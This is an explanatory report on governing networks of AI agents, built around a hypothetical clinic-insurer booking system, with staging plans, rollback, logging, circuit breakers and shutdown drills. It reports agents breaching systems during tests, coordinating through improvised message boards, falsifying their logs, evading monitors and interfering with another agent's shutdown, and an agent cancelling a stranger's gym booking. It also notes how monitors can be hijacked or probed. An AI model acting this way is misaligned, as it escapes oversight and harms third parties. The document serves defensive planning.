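Other AI developers also had containment failures. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Google and Meta had cases at Irregular, a contractor that tests AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Agents also accessed a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, and notification came late. Dubach reports that OpenAI has said the incidents at AISI and Irregular were separate from the attack on Hugging Face, so these are not all the same event.

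The Anthropic and OpenAI incidents had different causes and need different remedies. Anthropic's breaches came from misconfiguration, and a second person checking the setup might have prevented them. A mistake like that can let a single agent do damage without a network. OpenAI had made some poor design choices, such as the shared login, but its agents also found flaws that no checklist would have included, while safeguards were deliberately switched off. That attack depended on a network, because one agent's discovery became available to hundreds. It may not be an isolated case, since METR notes that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents with other companies' agents, and links to AISI's report.

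AISI's figures are useful because they include the runs where nothing went wrong. Something went wrong in 10 of the 122 runs, or about 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.5% to 14% if the runs were independent. Because these were security tests, it would be a mistake to apply the rate to agents that book appointments.

News of the Medicare case travelled slowly, as it did in the Hugging Face case. An organisation may have to discover for itself that someone else's agents have entered its systems.

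### Whether the failures carry over to public use

These incidents can be read as weak evidence about products. OpenAI had told its agents to hack something and had removed the filters that would have stopped them. A clinic's booking agent has a much more routine job and would ideally have all its safeguards on. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its public products, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some setups. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

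These results are preliminary, and they are OpenAI's own. Even a hundredfold reduction could leave many cases at scale. If 5% of agents with hopeless tasks misbehaved without safeguards and 0.05% did with them, a provider whose agents met a million hopeless tasks a day would still have 500 cases a day. But agents that misbehave so rarely might never find each other in large enough numbers to mount an attack like the one in July.

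The earliest signs also came from agents that nobody had asked to hack anything. On 8 May, an agent in a training run was filling in a spreadsheet that depended on files it could not open. It tried to break through the package store to reach the internet. The agent that wrote the first message four days later was looking for a protein database. Both agents were in training and lacked the safeguards of a finished product, but the security tests cannot explain their behavior. Impossible tasks are also common in ordinary work, such as when a booking agent deals with a patient who insists on seeing a doctor with no free appointments.

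The incident can also be read as a sign that if the developers with the most expertise cannot contain their own tests, nobody else should expect to do better. The UN's scientific panel on AI, a group of 40 independent experts, made the incident the subject of its first brief. The panel found failures in network isolation, login handling, monitoring and response, according to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

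This reading overstates what the incident can prove. OpenAI's expertise in building models doesn't make it expert at containing them, and several of its failures were ordinary ones that a good hospital IT department would recognise. It was also trying to contain a far more dangerous group of agents than any clinic will have.

Critics disagree about whether the models or the company deserve more attention. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the panel treated the breach mainly as a failure of model alignment and neglected corporate oversight and liability. The decision to let the run continue on 27 June supports their argument. The panel did address the company's part, though. Its announcement of the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (UN Independent International Scientific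 Panel on AI, 2026), says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. The panel's graver concern is that current training can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do, although it does not predict a severe loss of control. Better management would probably have prevented the July attack, but it is unclear how long such safeguards will work against agents that can understand and plan around them.

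The rate of misbehaviour in these tests is a poor guide to public products, but the organisational failures could happen almost anywhere. In May, a team failed to get its observation to the people who could act on it, and switching off the hacking filters did not cause that failure. The problem would be worse between a clinic and an insurer, because the person who notices something odd and the person who can stop the agent would work for different organisations. Their agents would share a calendar, which can carry notes as well as a software store can.

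Some proposed remedies apply to the agents, such as the stand-down drills in Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, which test whether agents working as a team stop when told to. The clinic could start with a simpler test before it connects. A receptionist could phone the insurer on a Saturday, report that the insurer's agent is leaving strange notes in the calendar, and see how long it takes to reach someone allowed to turn the agent off.

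## Widening deployment in stages

The clinic has now tested its connection to the insurer, restricted what the agents can reach, and found out whom to phone on a Saturday, so it can start including patients in the deployment. A stage is a period of deployment with fixed limits, and a gate is the decision at the end of a stage to go on, stay, go back or stop.

### What a stage fixes

A stage sets five limits:

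- who may join, such as one insurer and one clinic
- what agents may touch, such as the calendar but not medical records
- how freely they act, from proposing a booking to making it without asking anyone
- how many agents there are and how many patients they serve
- which strangers they may meet, meaning agents that no member of the network governs

These limits can be changed separately. An agent that suggests appointment times to 3,000 patients may be safer than one that pays claims for 30. A manager who reports only that the network has reached 10% of patients has left out the other limits, such as what the agents are allowed to do.

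The agents should also stay the same during a stage. Reid and colleagues point out that anyone who rewords an agent's prompt or adds a tool is effectively testing a different agent. If the insurer replaces its model in week five, the clinic should start the stage again. Suppliers update their models often, so this rule could keep a clinic in one stage for a long time. The clinic might reasonably ask the insurer to hold its updates until the next gate.

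### One change at a time

Suppose the clinic makes four changes on one Monday: it lets its agents book without approval, shows them treatment details, goes from 50 patients to 3,200, and admits patients' own agents. Two weeks later, people arrive for appointments that don't exist. Any one or combination of the four changes could be responsible, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible explanations. If the clinic had made only one change, it could undo that change and see whether the fault stopped.

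This costs time. If each change needs eight weeks of observation, making four in turn takes 32 weeks, while making them together takes eight.

The clinic could compromise by borrowing a method programmers use to find bugs. It makes all four changes at once, and if something breaks, it undoes two of them. That shows which pair caused the fault, and another round shows which of the two changes it was. Even when there is a fault, this takes 24 weeks, which is still faster than making the changes one at a time. But the fault reaches 3,200 patients instead of 50. The search can also mislead the clinic if a fault needs two changes at once. For example, agents that hoard appointments do serious damage only when patients' own agents are allowed in and there are many of them. Undoing either change would fix the problem, and the clinic would blame whichever one it happened to undo.

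Making changes one at a time doesn't fully solve this, since the clinic will tend to blame the latest change when the real cause is a combination of changes. But it does give the clinic a recent state, known to work, that it can return to.

Outside events can also make it hard to tell what caused a problem. If the insurer rewrites its rules in the same week that the clinic drops approvals, either change could make bookings go wrong. The clinic can keep some patients on the old limits for comparison. If both groups do worse, the dropped approvals are probably not to blame. This comparison is less reliable in a network than in a drug trial, because the two groups share a calendar. Agents acting for one group can take slots from the other, so dropping approvals for one group can make both do worse.

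### How existing schemes widen deployment

The best-known early example of staging in AI is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text, so it published four versions over nine months, starting with the smallest, and watched for misuse between releases.

Widening a network differs from releasing a model in two ways. First, a network's operator has more ways to reverse a step. The clinic can disconnect an agent, but OpenAI could only delay the next version of GPT-2, because nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. Second, the operator has more reasons to reverse a step, because a network can behave differently each time somebody joins, while a copy of GPT-2 works the same way however many people have it.

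In 2025, Reid and colleagues suggested a sequence of stages for networks that one organisation controls: simplified simulations, realistic tests in a sandbox, a small pilot with extra human oversight, and full deployment with monitoring. Each stage checks the assumptions of the one before, and if the results disagree, the team should find out why before continuing. Most of the sequence takes place before the public is involved, and the largest increase in exposure, from a small pilot to full deployment, happens in a single step.

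Sure (2026), in *CAGE-1*, a framework for companies that want to know whether an agent is ready, divides the range more finely by what the agent may do:

| Level | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| 0, experimental | Run in a sandbox, with no sensitive data |
| 1, assisted | Find and summarise approved information |
| 2, supervised | Prepare actions that a person must approve |
| 3, controlled | Carry out limited actions within set rules |
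| 4, assured | Carry out whole workflows, with monitoring and records that let auditors replay its decisions |

Sure advises most companies to start at levels 1 and 2, and offers a 90-day plan. A company spends the first month choosing two or three uses and setting their boundaries, the second writing tests, and the third scoring the agents and deciding. In one worked example, an agent prepares a $75,000 payment at a company that requires extra approval above $50,000, and the payment has no effect until the approver signs.

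*CAGE-1* is one author's independent report, and its cases are illustrations rather than results from real deployments. It also rates a company's own agents, so it doesn't show what happens when those agents interact with others. Even if a thousand patients each had a level 4 agent, those agents could together empty the clinic's calendar.

The guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its four partner countries recommends starting agents on low-risk tasks and gradually increasing their access and autonomy. It says organisations should keep evaluating agents to decide when to expand or reduce their scope, prevent agents approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier work by themselves, and put reversibility ahead of efficiency. The guidance is meant for both ministries and small suppliers, so it understandably gives no durations or thresholds. Each organisation therefore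 has to set its own criteria for moving from one stage to the next.

OpenAI staged the release of its GPT-6 Astra model by capability, which let it give many people most of the model's abilities while it studied how a few used the rest. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that a small group of testers would get the advanced cybersecurity abilities first, followed by members of Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders. According to Fortune (2026), the testers included the United States government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the public version could review code for security problems but blocked requests to create attacks.

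The weak point in this staged release is the condition for widening access. OpenAI told Fortune that it would widen access once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration" and could help defenders while reducing the potential for misuse. It gave no date or measurable test, so outsiders can't tell whether Astra has met the condition. A first stage with no detected problems is also reassuring only if the monitors would have caught them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to, although it was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions overall.

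Widening access slowly has a drawback for people who don't have it yet. In November, OpenAI offered a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a limited number of customers who test defences by attacking them. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage. Attackers can use openly available models with the guardrails removed, without waiting to be given access.

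None of these schemes covers how quickly to increase the number of interacting agents or when to admit unknown participants. Those may be the most important limits for a network.

### A five-stage plan for the clinic

Suppose the clinic has 3,200 patients. It starts with itself, the insurer and 50 patients chosen at random. The two agents exchange free times and reference numbers but no medical details, and a receptionist approves every booking. The clinic sends patients' own agents to the phone line. Each later stage changes one limit:

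| Stage | What changes | Length | Go on if | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing yet | 4 weeks | Receptionists reject at most 1 proposal in 50 | Receptionists book by phone |
| 2 | Agents book without approval, and receptionists check afterwards | 6 weeks | Wrong bookings are no more common than by phone | Receptionists approve every booking again |
| 3 | Agents exchange treatment details and decisions about cover | 8 weeks | No record reaches the wrong party, and wrong bills stay within the predicted rate | Agents lose access to medical details, and receptionists phone the insurer |
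| 4 | The number of patients rises to 200, then 800, then 3,200 | 12 weeks, 4 at each size | Errors and waits per patient do not rise with numbers | The clinic returns to the last size that worked, and other patients phone |
| 5 | Patients' own agents may book one appointment each, up to 10% of all bookings | 12 weeks | Patients without agents wait no longer than before | The clinic blocks new requests from agents but honours existing bookings |

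The plan takes 42 weeks if the deployment passes every gate on the first attempt. These numbers are illustrative, and how much evidence to require at each gate is a question about readiness. The plan never changes who may join. If a second insurer joined, its agent would interpret "authorised" in its own way, so the clinic should try it on a small group before connecting everyone.

This order limits the damage from faults. The clinic adds treatment details before large numbers of people, so a disagreement about what "authorised" means would produce wrong bills for at most 50 people rather than 3,200. It adds strangers last because it has the least control over them, and by then it will have seven months of ordinary traffic to compare them with.

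Each stage has to last long enough for its faults to appear. The third stage lasts eight weeks because a patient may get her bill a month after treatment, so a four-week stage could end before the first wrong bill arrived.

The clinic can predict how many patients will get wrong bills in that stage. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate in simulation by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation matches reality less closely. If 1% of simulated patients got a wrong bill and the clinic chooses a factor of 3, it should expect 3%, or one or two of its 50 patients. If six get wrong bills, the simulation almost certainly missed something, because a true rate of 3% would produce that many less than once in 200 trials. The clinic should find out what the simulation missed before adding patients, even if it can easily correct six bills by hand.

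The third stage goes beyond the official advice to use agents only for non-sensitive tasks, so a cautious clinic could skip it. Deployment can stop at any stage and the network can still be useful.

### How staging goes wrong

Pilots often have more human oversight than the full deployment will, and Reid and colleagues warn that this can mask coordination problems. Suppose 4% of the agents' proposed bookings are wrong and receptionists catch nine in ten of them. Patients then see errors in only 0.4% of bookings. When the clinic drops the approvals, that rate rises to 4%, although the agents are no worse. The first gate is therefore based on the number of rejected proposals rather than complaints, because a gap between what the agents propose and what patients receive is the warning sign. This count will still miss errors that staff fix informally, such as when a receptionist spots an odd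 booking and phones the patient without recording it.

The people in a pilot may also be unusually careful. Volunteers for a trial of booking agents probably like new technology and read their confirmation messages. Choosing patients at random helps, but some will refuse, and those who agree know they are in a trial. If this is a problem, errors in the fourth stage would jump among new patients but not among the original 50. If both groups do worse, the increase in numbers is a more likely cause.

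Some faults are nearly invisible at small scale because they depend on pairs of patients. Suppose that in any month there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that two particular patients' requests collide and both get the same slot:

| Patients | Pairs of patients | Expected collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,225 | One in about 7 years |
| 200 | 19,900 | One in about 5 months |
| 800 | 319,600 | About 3 a month |
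| 3,200 | 5,118,400 | About 51 a month |

The number of patients grows 64-fold from top to bottom, while the number of collisions grows more than 4,000-fold. If the clinic went straight from 50 patients to 3,200, its pilot would almost certainly show no collisions and the full network would fail every day. With the intermediate steps, the clinic will probably see a few collisions at 800 patients and can fix the calendar before expanding further. Intermediate steps help less with faults that appear suddenly at a threshold, since the threshold might lie between 800 and 3,200.

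Gates can also become formalities. By the end of the fourth stage, the clinic will have spent 30 weeks on the project, and someone will probably have promised the insurer a finishing date. One sign of trouble is a team that announces the next stage before the gate or relaxes a threshold after seeing the results. Another is a long record of gates where the decision was always to proceed. The clinic can write down its thresholds in advance and give the decision to someone who gains nothing from finishing on time, perhaps a doctor from another practice. It should also budget for at least one repeated stage, because otherwise repeating one will look like a failure.

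Developers can hold back even an expensive product. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. But a spokesperson told Fortune that the company had paused everything after the attack on Hugging Face, so it took a serious incident to cause the delay.

Finally, patients may connect their own agents before the clinic is ready. The plan admits these agents after 30 weeks, but nothing stops a patient from using one on the booking page on the first day. The clinic might notice forms completed in two seconds, or requests that bypass the web page altogether. It should look for these signs from the start, because otherwise its record of ordinary traffic will include patients' agents.

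Detection will miss some agents, so the clinic should apply its limits to everyone. If the booking system itself refuses a second appointment, it doesn't matter much whether a person or an agent asked for it. A rule that exists only on the web page won't work, and an Australian gym seems to have found this out.

### The waiting list and what rollback requires

In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that a man had asked his OpenClaw agent to book his gym classes. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*, the gym's website showed members a limit on how far ahead they could book, but the underlying system did not enforce it. The agent booked classes months earlier than the limit allowed.

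The man was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether he could move up. Information Age reports that the agent found the system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by cancelling the first person's place, which moved the man from fourth to third. When he asked the agent to undo the cancellation, it said it couldn't add the person back. That person would have had to rejoin at the end of the list, and IBTimes UK found no sign that anyone had told them what happened.

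The story depends heavily on the man's own account. He works for a company that sells AI products, and Information Age notes that many readers were sceptical for that reason. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI, uses the word "reportedly" in its summary. The case is therefore weak evidence about how often agents do such things. It is still a useful example of rollback because it describes an ordinary problem, a booking system that made it easy to remove someone and hard to put them back.

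In a notice about the case, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised people to restrict agents to low-risk tasks and to review the agents' actions, especially when other people could be affected. But booking a gym class sounds low-risk. The risk came from what the agent could access, which neither its owner nor the gym had limited. An organisation that chooses an agent's first tasks by how harmless they sound could also fail to limit its access.

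The directorate's earlier guidance recommends keeping old versions of an agent so that its owner can return to one that worked. Reverting stops new errors without repairing those already made. If the gym-goer had reinstalled the previous week's OpenClaw, the stranger would still have been off the list. Rollback means returning to an earlier stage while the work continues, so the clinic needs data it can restore and people who can take over.

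The clinic needs a record of every change to the calendar, showing the entry before and after and which agent changed it, so that it can reverse the bad changes and keep the rest. A nightly copy isn't enough. If the agents start cancelling the wrong appointments on Tuesday and a receptionist notices on Thursday, restoring Monday night's copy would bring back the lost appointments but erase two days of good bookings. For a waiting list, the record must also include each person's position, so that anyone wrongly removed can get their place back instead of going to the end.

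Even with a good record, reversing an agent's action will sometimes conflict with what has happened since. If the clinic has given a cancelled slot to another patient, two people now have a claim to it, and someone has to phone one of them. The clinic could reduce these conflicts by holding a slot empty for an hour after an agent cancels it, though a few appointments would go unused. The insurer also has to reverse its own agent's actions. If the clinic restores a booking but the insurer's agent has withdrawn approval for the treatment, the patient may come in for the treatment and then be billed for it.

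Rollback also needs enough staff. Suppose the full network makes 160 bookings a day and a receptionist takes six minutes to make one by phone. Taking over would require 16 hours of work a day, or two full-time receptionists working only on bookings. If the clinic has kept only one, it can return to phone bookings for only half its patients and can't carry out the full rollback it planned.

The receptionists need practice as well. The clinic could handle all its bookings by phone one morning a month and measure how many patients it serves and how long they wait. This is annoying for everyone involved, but it is the least disruptive way to discover that a password has expired, or that the insurer has closed its phone line because other clinics no longer call.

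The results should factor into the decision at the next gate. If two receptionists resign in the seventh month, the clinic has lost its ability to roll back, even though no agent has changed. It should stay at its current stage until it has trained their replacements.

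## Watching a running network and stopping it

Returning to an earlier stage of deployment helps only if somebody notices the fault in time and can stop the agents causing it. This is harder in a network than with a single agent, because the agent that does the damage may be several steps away from the one that made the mistake.

### Tracing one wrong booking

A patient arrives on Friday 20 November for a knee injection, and the receptionist finds her in the calendar for 14 December. The calendar also shows that the clinic's booking agent moved the appointment. With no other records, the clinic would probably blame the booking agent and rewrite its instructions. But suppose the clinic and the insurer both kept logs and can combine them:

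| Time | Agent | Owner | Asked by | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Booking | Clinic | Patient | Asks whether she has cover on 20 November |
| 14:02:11 | Billing | Clinic | Booking | Passes the question to the insurer |
| 14:02:13 | Approvals | Insurer | Billing | Starts a temporary agent to look up her policy |
| 14:02:15 | Lookup | Insurer | Approvals | Reads the start date "12/11" as 11 December |
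| 14:02:16 | Approvals | Insurer | Billing | Replies that her cover starts on 11 December |
| 14:02:18 | Booking | Clinic | Patient | Moves the appointment to 14 December |

The insurer had written 12 November as "12/11", and the lookup agent read it as 11 December. Every other agent acted correctly on what it received. The insurer can fix the fault for every clinic by changing how it writes dates, whereas new instructions for the booking agent would have fixed nothing.

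The lookup agent existed for about two seconds, so it has to be identifiable after it is gone. Tomašev and colleagues want each agent to register its owner and carry an unforgeable cryptographic identifier. An owner would be responsible for any agent that its own agents create, so the insurer would be responsible for the lookup agent. A security executive in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* recommends keeping an agent's identity separate from that of the person who launched it. If the booking agent used a receptionist's login, the log would wrongly show that she had moved the appointment.

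Identifying patients' agents is more delicate, because compulsory identification would make people easy to track. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, compares agent identifiers to business registrations and would often leave them optional. A third party could still require an identifier before exchanging private data or money. The clinic might show open appointments to any agent but require identification to book one.

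The "asked by" column records who delegated each task. MCP and A2A don't provide this record, so the clinic and the insurer would have to agree to attach a job number to every request. Without the insurer's half of the log, the clinic could trace the problem only as far as a wrong date from an agent it can't inspect.

The clinic and the insurer also both need to trust the log. Tomašev and colleagues recommend a log that people can add to but not alter. Each entry contains a hash, a short code that a program calculates from the previous entry. If someone at the insurer later changes "11 December" to "12 November", the hash in the next entry no longer matches. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate the hash in every later entry. The clinic and the insurer can detect even that if they exchange their latest hashes every evening.

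A chain of hashes preserves false entries as well as true ones, and METR found that some agents in OpenAI's July tests had falsified parts of their own records. The software around the model should therefore write the log. It should record what the agent read as well as what it answered, because the answer "11 December" alone wouldn't show that the date the agent read was ambiguous. Asking the agent afterwards is a poor substitute, since Shavit and colleagues warn that a model is likely to make up its reasons. Detailed logs also give the clinic a second store of medical information to protect.

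Some failures occur without any single entry being wrong. When patients' agents hoard appointments, for example, each booking may be valid. Reid and colleagues note that such outcomes have no single point of failure. The clinic can detect them only by measuring the whole network.

### Signs that appear only across the network

Tomašev and colleagues propose several indicators for agent markets. The clinic could adapt four of them:

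| Indicator | What to count | Possible fault | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction rate | Calendar changes per minute | Two agents keep reversing each other's changes | Flu season |
| Concentration of resources | Share of free slots that the ten largest holders have | Hoarding | A care home books for 40 residents |
| New agents | Agents that each agent starts per hour | A job that keeps delegating to itself | The insurer is clearing a backlog |
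| Clusters of communication | Groups that exchange more messages than their jobs need | Collusion or a hidden message board | A complicated case |

To find clusters, the operator maps each agent as a point and each pair that exchanges messages as a line, then looks for groups with unusually dense connections. Tomašev and colleagues caution that the existing methods come from research on human social networks. Agents, unlike people, can be copied or deleted during a study. The map would also not show collusion through public prices, as in Anthropic's experiment, so someone has to watch the prices too.

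Activity that should never happen is the easiest to interpret. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes guidance that three American agencies published in October for companies that train and test highly capable AI. The agencies suggest placing canaries, or decoys, where an agent would find them only by leaving its permitted area. The clinic could add a fictitious patient to its medical records. No agent needs her file for legitimate work, so any agent that opens it has either gone astray or received permissions it shouldn't have.

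### Why human review saturates

A network of 1,000 agents that each take 60 actions an hour produces 60,000 actions an hour. If software flags 1% of them, people have 600 to review every hour. At two minutes per flag, a reviewer handles 30 an hour, so the network needs 20 reviewers at any one time. Covering every hour of the week takes 96 people working 35 hours each. A single hour with 1,200 flags would leave them 600 behind, and they would never catch up, because ordinary flags already take all their time.

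Hiring more reviewers doesn't help with a fault that spreads faster than anyone can read. Suppose a fault starts in one agent and the number of affected agents doubles every 30 seconds. In the two minutes that a reviewer spends on the first flag, the fault reaches 16 agents. It would reach every agent in a network of 1,000 in about five minutes, or somewhat longer if the spread slows as fewer healthy agents remain. In a large enough network, it would reach about a million agents in ten minutes.

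The usual proposal is to have AI systems monitor the agents, because they work at the same speed. Shavit and colleagues point out that recognising a mistake may be easier than doing the job correctly, so a smaller and cheaper model might be enough, but it might miss what a more capable agent does. Using the same model for both jobs could double the running cost, which tempts companies in a competitive market to cut back on monitoring.

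The main objection to monitors is that they share the agents' weaknesses. A malicious instruction that hijacks the booking agent may also hijack the monitor that reads it, and then no one gets a report. If such instructions hijack the agent 5% of the time and independently fool the monitor 5% of the time, one attempt in 400 gets past both. If the monitor runs on the same model and fails whenever the agent does, one in 20 gets past both. A monitor may also adopt the viewpoint of the agents it reviews, as METR's reviewing agents often did.

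Monitors are still worth using despite this objection, but it is a reason to build them differently. The clinic could use a model from another developer. To leave an attacker less room to insert instructions, it could show that model times, amounts and agent identities instead of free text. An ordinary program can enforce simple limits. The American guidance also recommends attacking the monitors deliberately to test them, and having a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. Without these measures, operators could mistake a broken monitor for one that has found no problems.

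### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker can limit a fault that nobody has understood yet. Tomašev and colleagues want the response to come in tiers, from slowing particular agents, or charging them more for each transaction, to pausing all non-essential activity. A version for the clinic might look like this:

| Trigger | Automatic response | Who lifts it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent makes five times its usual number of requests | The system accepts one request a minute from it | Nobody, it ends after an hour |
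| One owner's agents hold more than 2% of free slots | That owner has to phone to book more | A receptionist |
| Calendar changes reach three times the usual number for that hour of the week | Agents can only propose changes | The practice manager |
| Changes keep rising for five more minutes, or several agents open the decoy record | All agents lose access | The practice manager, after a full check |

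Slowing agents can be nearly as good as stopping them. A fault that starts in one agent and doubles its reach every 30 seconds could spread through the whole network in ten minutes. If cutting the agents' messages to a tenth of the usual rate also makes the fault spread a tenth as fast, its reach doubles every five minutes, and after ten minutes it has reached only four agents.

Most alarms will be false if the limits are tight. Suppose the breaker checks the calendar every minute for ten hours a day and trips when the number of changes is more than three standard deviations above average. If traffic follows a normal distribution, this happens by chance in 0.135% of minutes, or about 200 times in a year of 250 working days. Under the same assumption, a limit of five standard deviations would reduce that to once in about 23 years. But real traffic has more extremes than a normal distribution,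 and the higher limit would miss milder faults. The clinic could instead set the breaker to trip only after three bad minutes in a row, but the fault in the earlier example would double four more times during the extra two minutes.

False alarms matter because halting causes harm too. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, an executive at the security company Illumio warns that losing access to a model businesses depend on could disrupt their workflows overnight. Bills before the United States Congress would require developers to be able to shut their models down, so a halt could also come from a company the clinic has never dealt with. An attacker who learned how to trip the breaker could close the clinic's bookings at any time.

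The timing of a halt also matters. Shavit and colleagues give the example of an agent that is stopped after sending two of the five invitations to a meeting. They suggest that agents prepare a fallback before they begin, such as a script that tells the two invitees the meeting may not happen. Similarly, if an agent rescheduling a patient cancels the old appointment and is halted before it books a new one, the patient has no appointment. The clinic can avoid this by making its agents book the new slot before they release the old one.

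Agents may also adapt to a limit once they or their owners know it. If the system slows any agent that makes 100 requests an hour, an agent that learns from experience may settle at 99, without any intention to deceive. An owner could also split the work among ten agents, which is one reason to count requests by owner. Tomašev and colleagues recommend hidden limits that change over time, comparing them to the methods of financial auditors. Even a hidden limit is easy to find by trial and error if it stays fixed. If it lies between 1 and 1,024 requests, an agent that halves the range with each attempt can find it in ten. But honest users can't follow a rule they can't see, so the clinic should publish its rule of one appointment per patient and hide only the settings of its alarms.

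Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers for decades, and their record is mixed. American exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous close, halt it again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. The 7% limit was reached on four days in March 2020. On one of them, 16 March, the index closed 12% down. The halt gave traders time to think but did not reverse the fall, and nobody knows how prices would have moved without it.

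China introduced a stock market circuit breaker in January 2016, with limits at 5% and 7%. It closed the market for the day twice within four days, and regulators then suspended it. Many observers blamed a magnet effect, in which traders who see a limit approaching rush to sell before trading stops. Economists still disagree about how common this effect is. Patients' agents could similarly rush to book appointments if they learned that bookings were about to close.

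Stock markets are also easier to monitor and pause than agent networks. An exchange handles every trade on its own system, has a price index that everybody accepts as a measure of trouble, and can usually make traders wait 15 minutes without much harm. The clinic sees only its own part of the network, and a pause could make patients who are in pain wait longer for care.

### Stopping agents that have delegated their work

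When the practice manager orders a halt, the booking agent may already have asked the insurer's agent for approval, queued a text message and started another agent to search for cancellations. Shutting down the booking agent stops none of these. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* notes that stopping an agent may likewise not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent. It also cites guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which says that emergency controls may need to cut network access and the links between agents and the computers that run their models.

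Stopping a network therefore takes several steps. The clinic first blocks its agents from starting new agents and revokes their credentials, including any they have passed on. It then uses the delegation log to find every task still running and cancels what it can. If that is too slow, it cuts the agents off from their models. Finally, it checks the calendar for actions that took effect before the halt. The delegation log must be stored outside the agents, or shutting down the booking agent could destroy the only list of what it had started.

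The log may miss some tasks, and expiring credentials help stop those. Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, suggests giving agents credentials that expire at a set time and making delegated tasks inherit the same limits. If the clinic's credentials last five minutes and a server keeps renewing them, switching off the renewals stops every agent that relies on them within five minutes, including any nobody knew about. The drawback is that a crash of that server also stops all of these agents.

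None of these steps should depend on agents passing on the order. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* describes a September study of 17 models in which some agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in controlled tests.

The clinic can lock the insurer's agent out of its calendar, but it can't stop that agent from cancelling an approval on the insurer's own system. This kind of gap may be common. Oren Perez's paper *The Law of Stop* found that about 80% of 1,213 AI incidents had no usable stop, according to Financial Express. In four out of five of those cases, or roughly 64% of all the incidents, the missing element was legal rather than technical. The figures probably overstate the problem, because an agent that somebody stops in time is less likely to become a reported incident. The clinic can close its own gap cheaply with a contract that names who at the insurer must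 stop the agent when the clinic asks, and how quickly.

Restarting needs as much care as stopping. Tomašev and colleagues would allow full operation to resume only after someone has classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. The American guidance says that before restarting any agents, operators should preserve what investigators will need and check that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work. The clinic should also remove any instructions and credentials that the agents left in shared files, since OpenAI's agents regained access in July using material that earlier agents had stored.

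A restart can look like a fault. If the clinic normally gets 20 booking requests an hour and stops taking them for three hours, about 60 requests will be waiting, plus repeated attempts by some agents. Letting them all in at once could trip the breaker again, so the clinic should admit them gradually.

### Scoring a stand-down drill

In November 2026, Homeland Security Newswire proposed that organisations give agents no access to their systems until the agents have passed a stand-down drill as a team. The drill has to check that the agents are doing nothing and can no longer reach any system, and an agent's reply of "stopped" doesn't prove either.

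Tsipursky describes a practical test. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless, simulated changes, then withdraws permission halfway through, while some actions are still in a queue. Someone then checks independently whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials became invalid, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded what happened. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* adds a requirement that people using defence systems be able to continue the essential work without the AI, which applies equally well to the clinic.

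Neither article offers a scoring scheme, but the clinic could build one from their requirements. It sets up 40 simulated bookings that involve its own agents and the insurer's, and orders the halt at a random moment. The time limits here are illustrative:

| What to check | How to check it | Standard for a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Agents have stopped | Read the calendar and claims systems, not the agents' reports | No action more than 10 seconds after the order |
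| Access has ended | Try every credential, including those passed to other agents | The systems refuse all of them |
| Delegated tasks have ended | Compare with a list that the testers made separately | None is still running |
| Queued actions have stopped | Wait until each was due | None takes effect |
| No job is half finished | Count each simulated patient's appointments | Exactly one each |
| The log is complete | Ask an outsider to reconstruct five bookings | All five match what happened |
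| Work continues | Time the first booking by phone | Within 15 minutes |

The clinic shouldn't average these results. Suppose 39 of the 40 bookings stop within ten seconds, but one of the insurer's temporary agents holds its own credential and carries on for four minutes. An average would score the drill at 97.5%. In a real emergency, that agent might be the faulty one, so the drill should count as a failure until the insurer fixes the problem.

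At least one drill should include an uncooperative agent, which testers can simulate by replacing one agent with a simple program that ignores every stop message. If the program keeps changing the calendar, the agents passed earlier drills only because they obeyed, and the clinic still has no control that works without their help. Testing this way also reduces the worry that agents might recognise a drill and behave better than usual, because revoking an agent's credentials stops it however it behaves.

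### Detection lags behind containment

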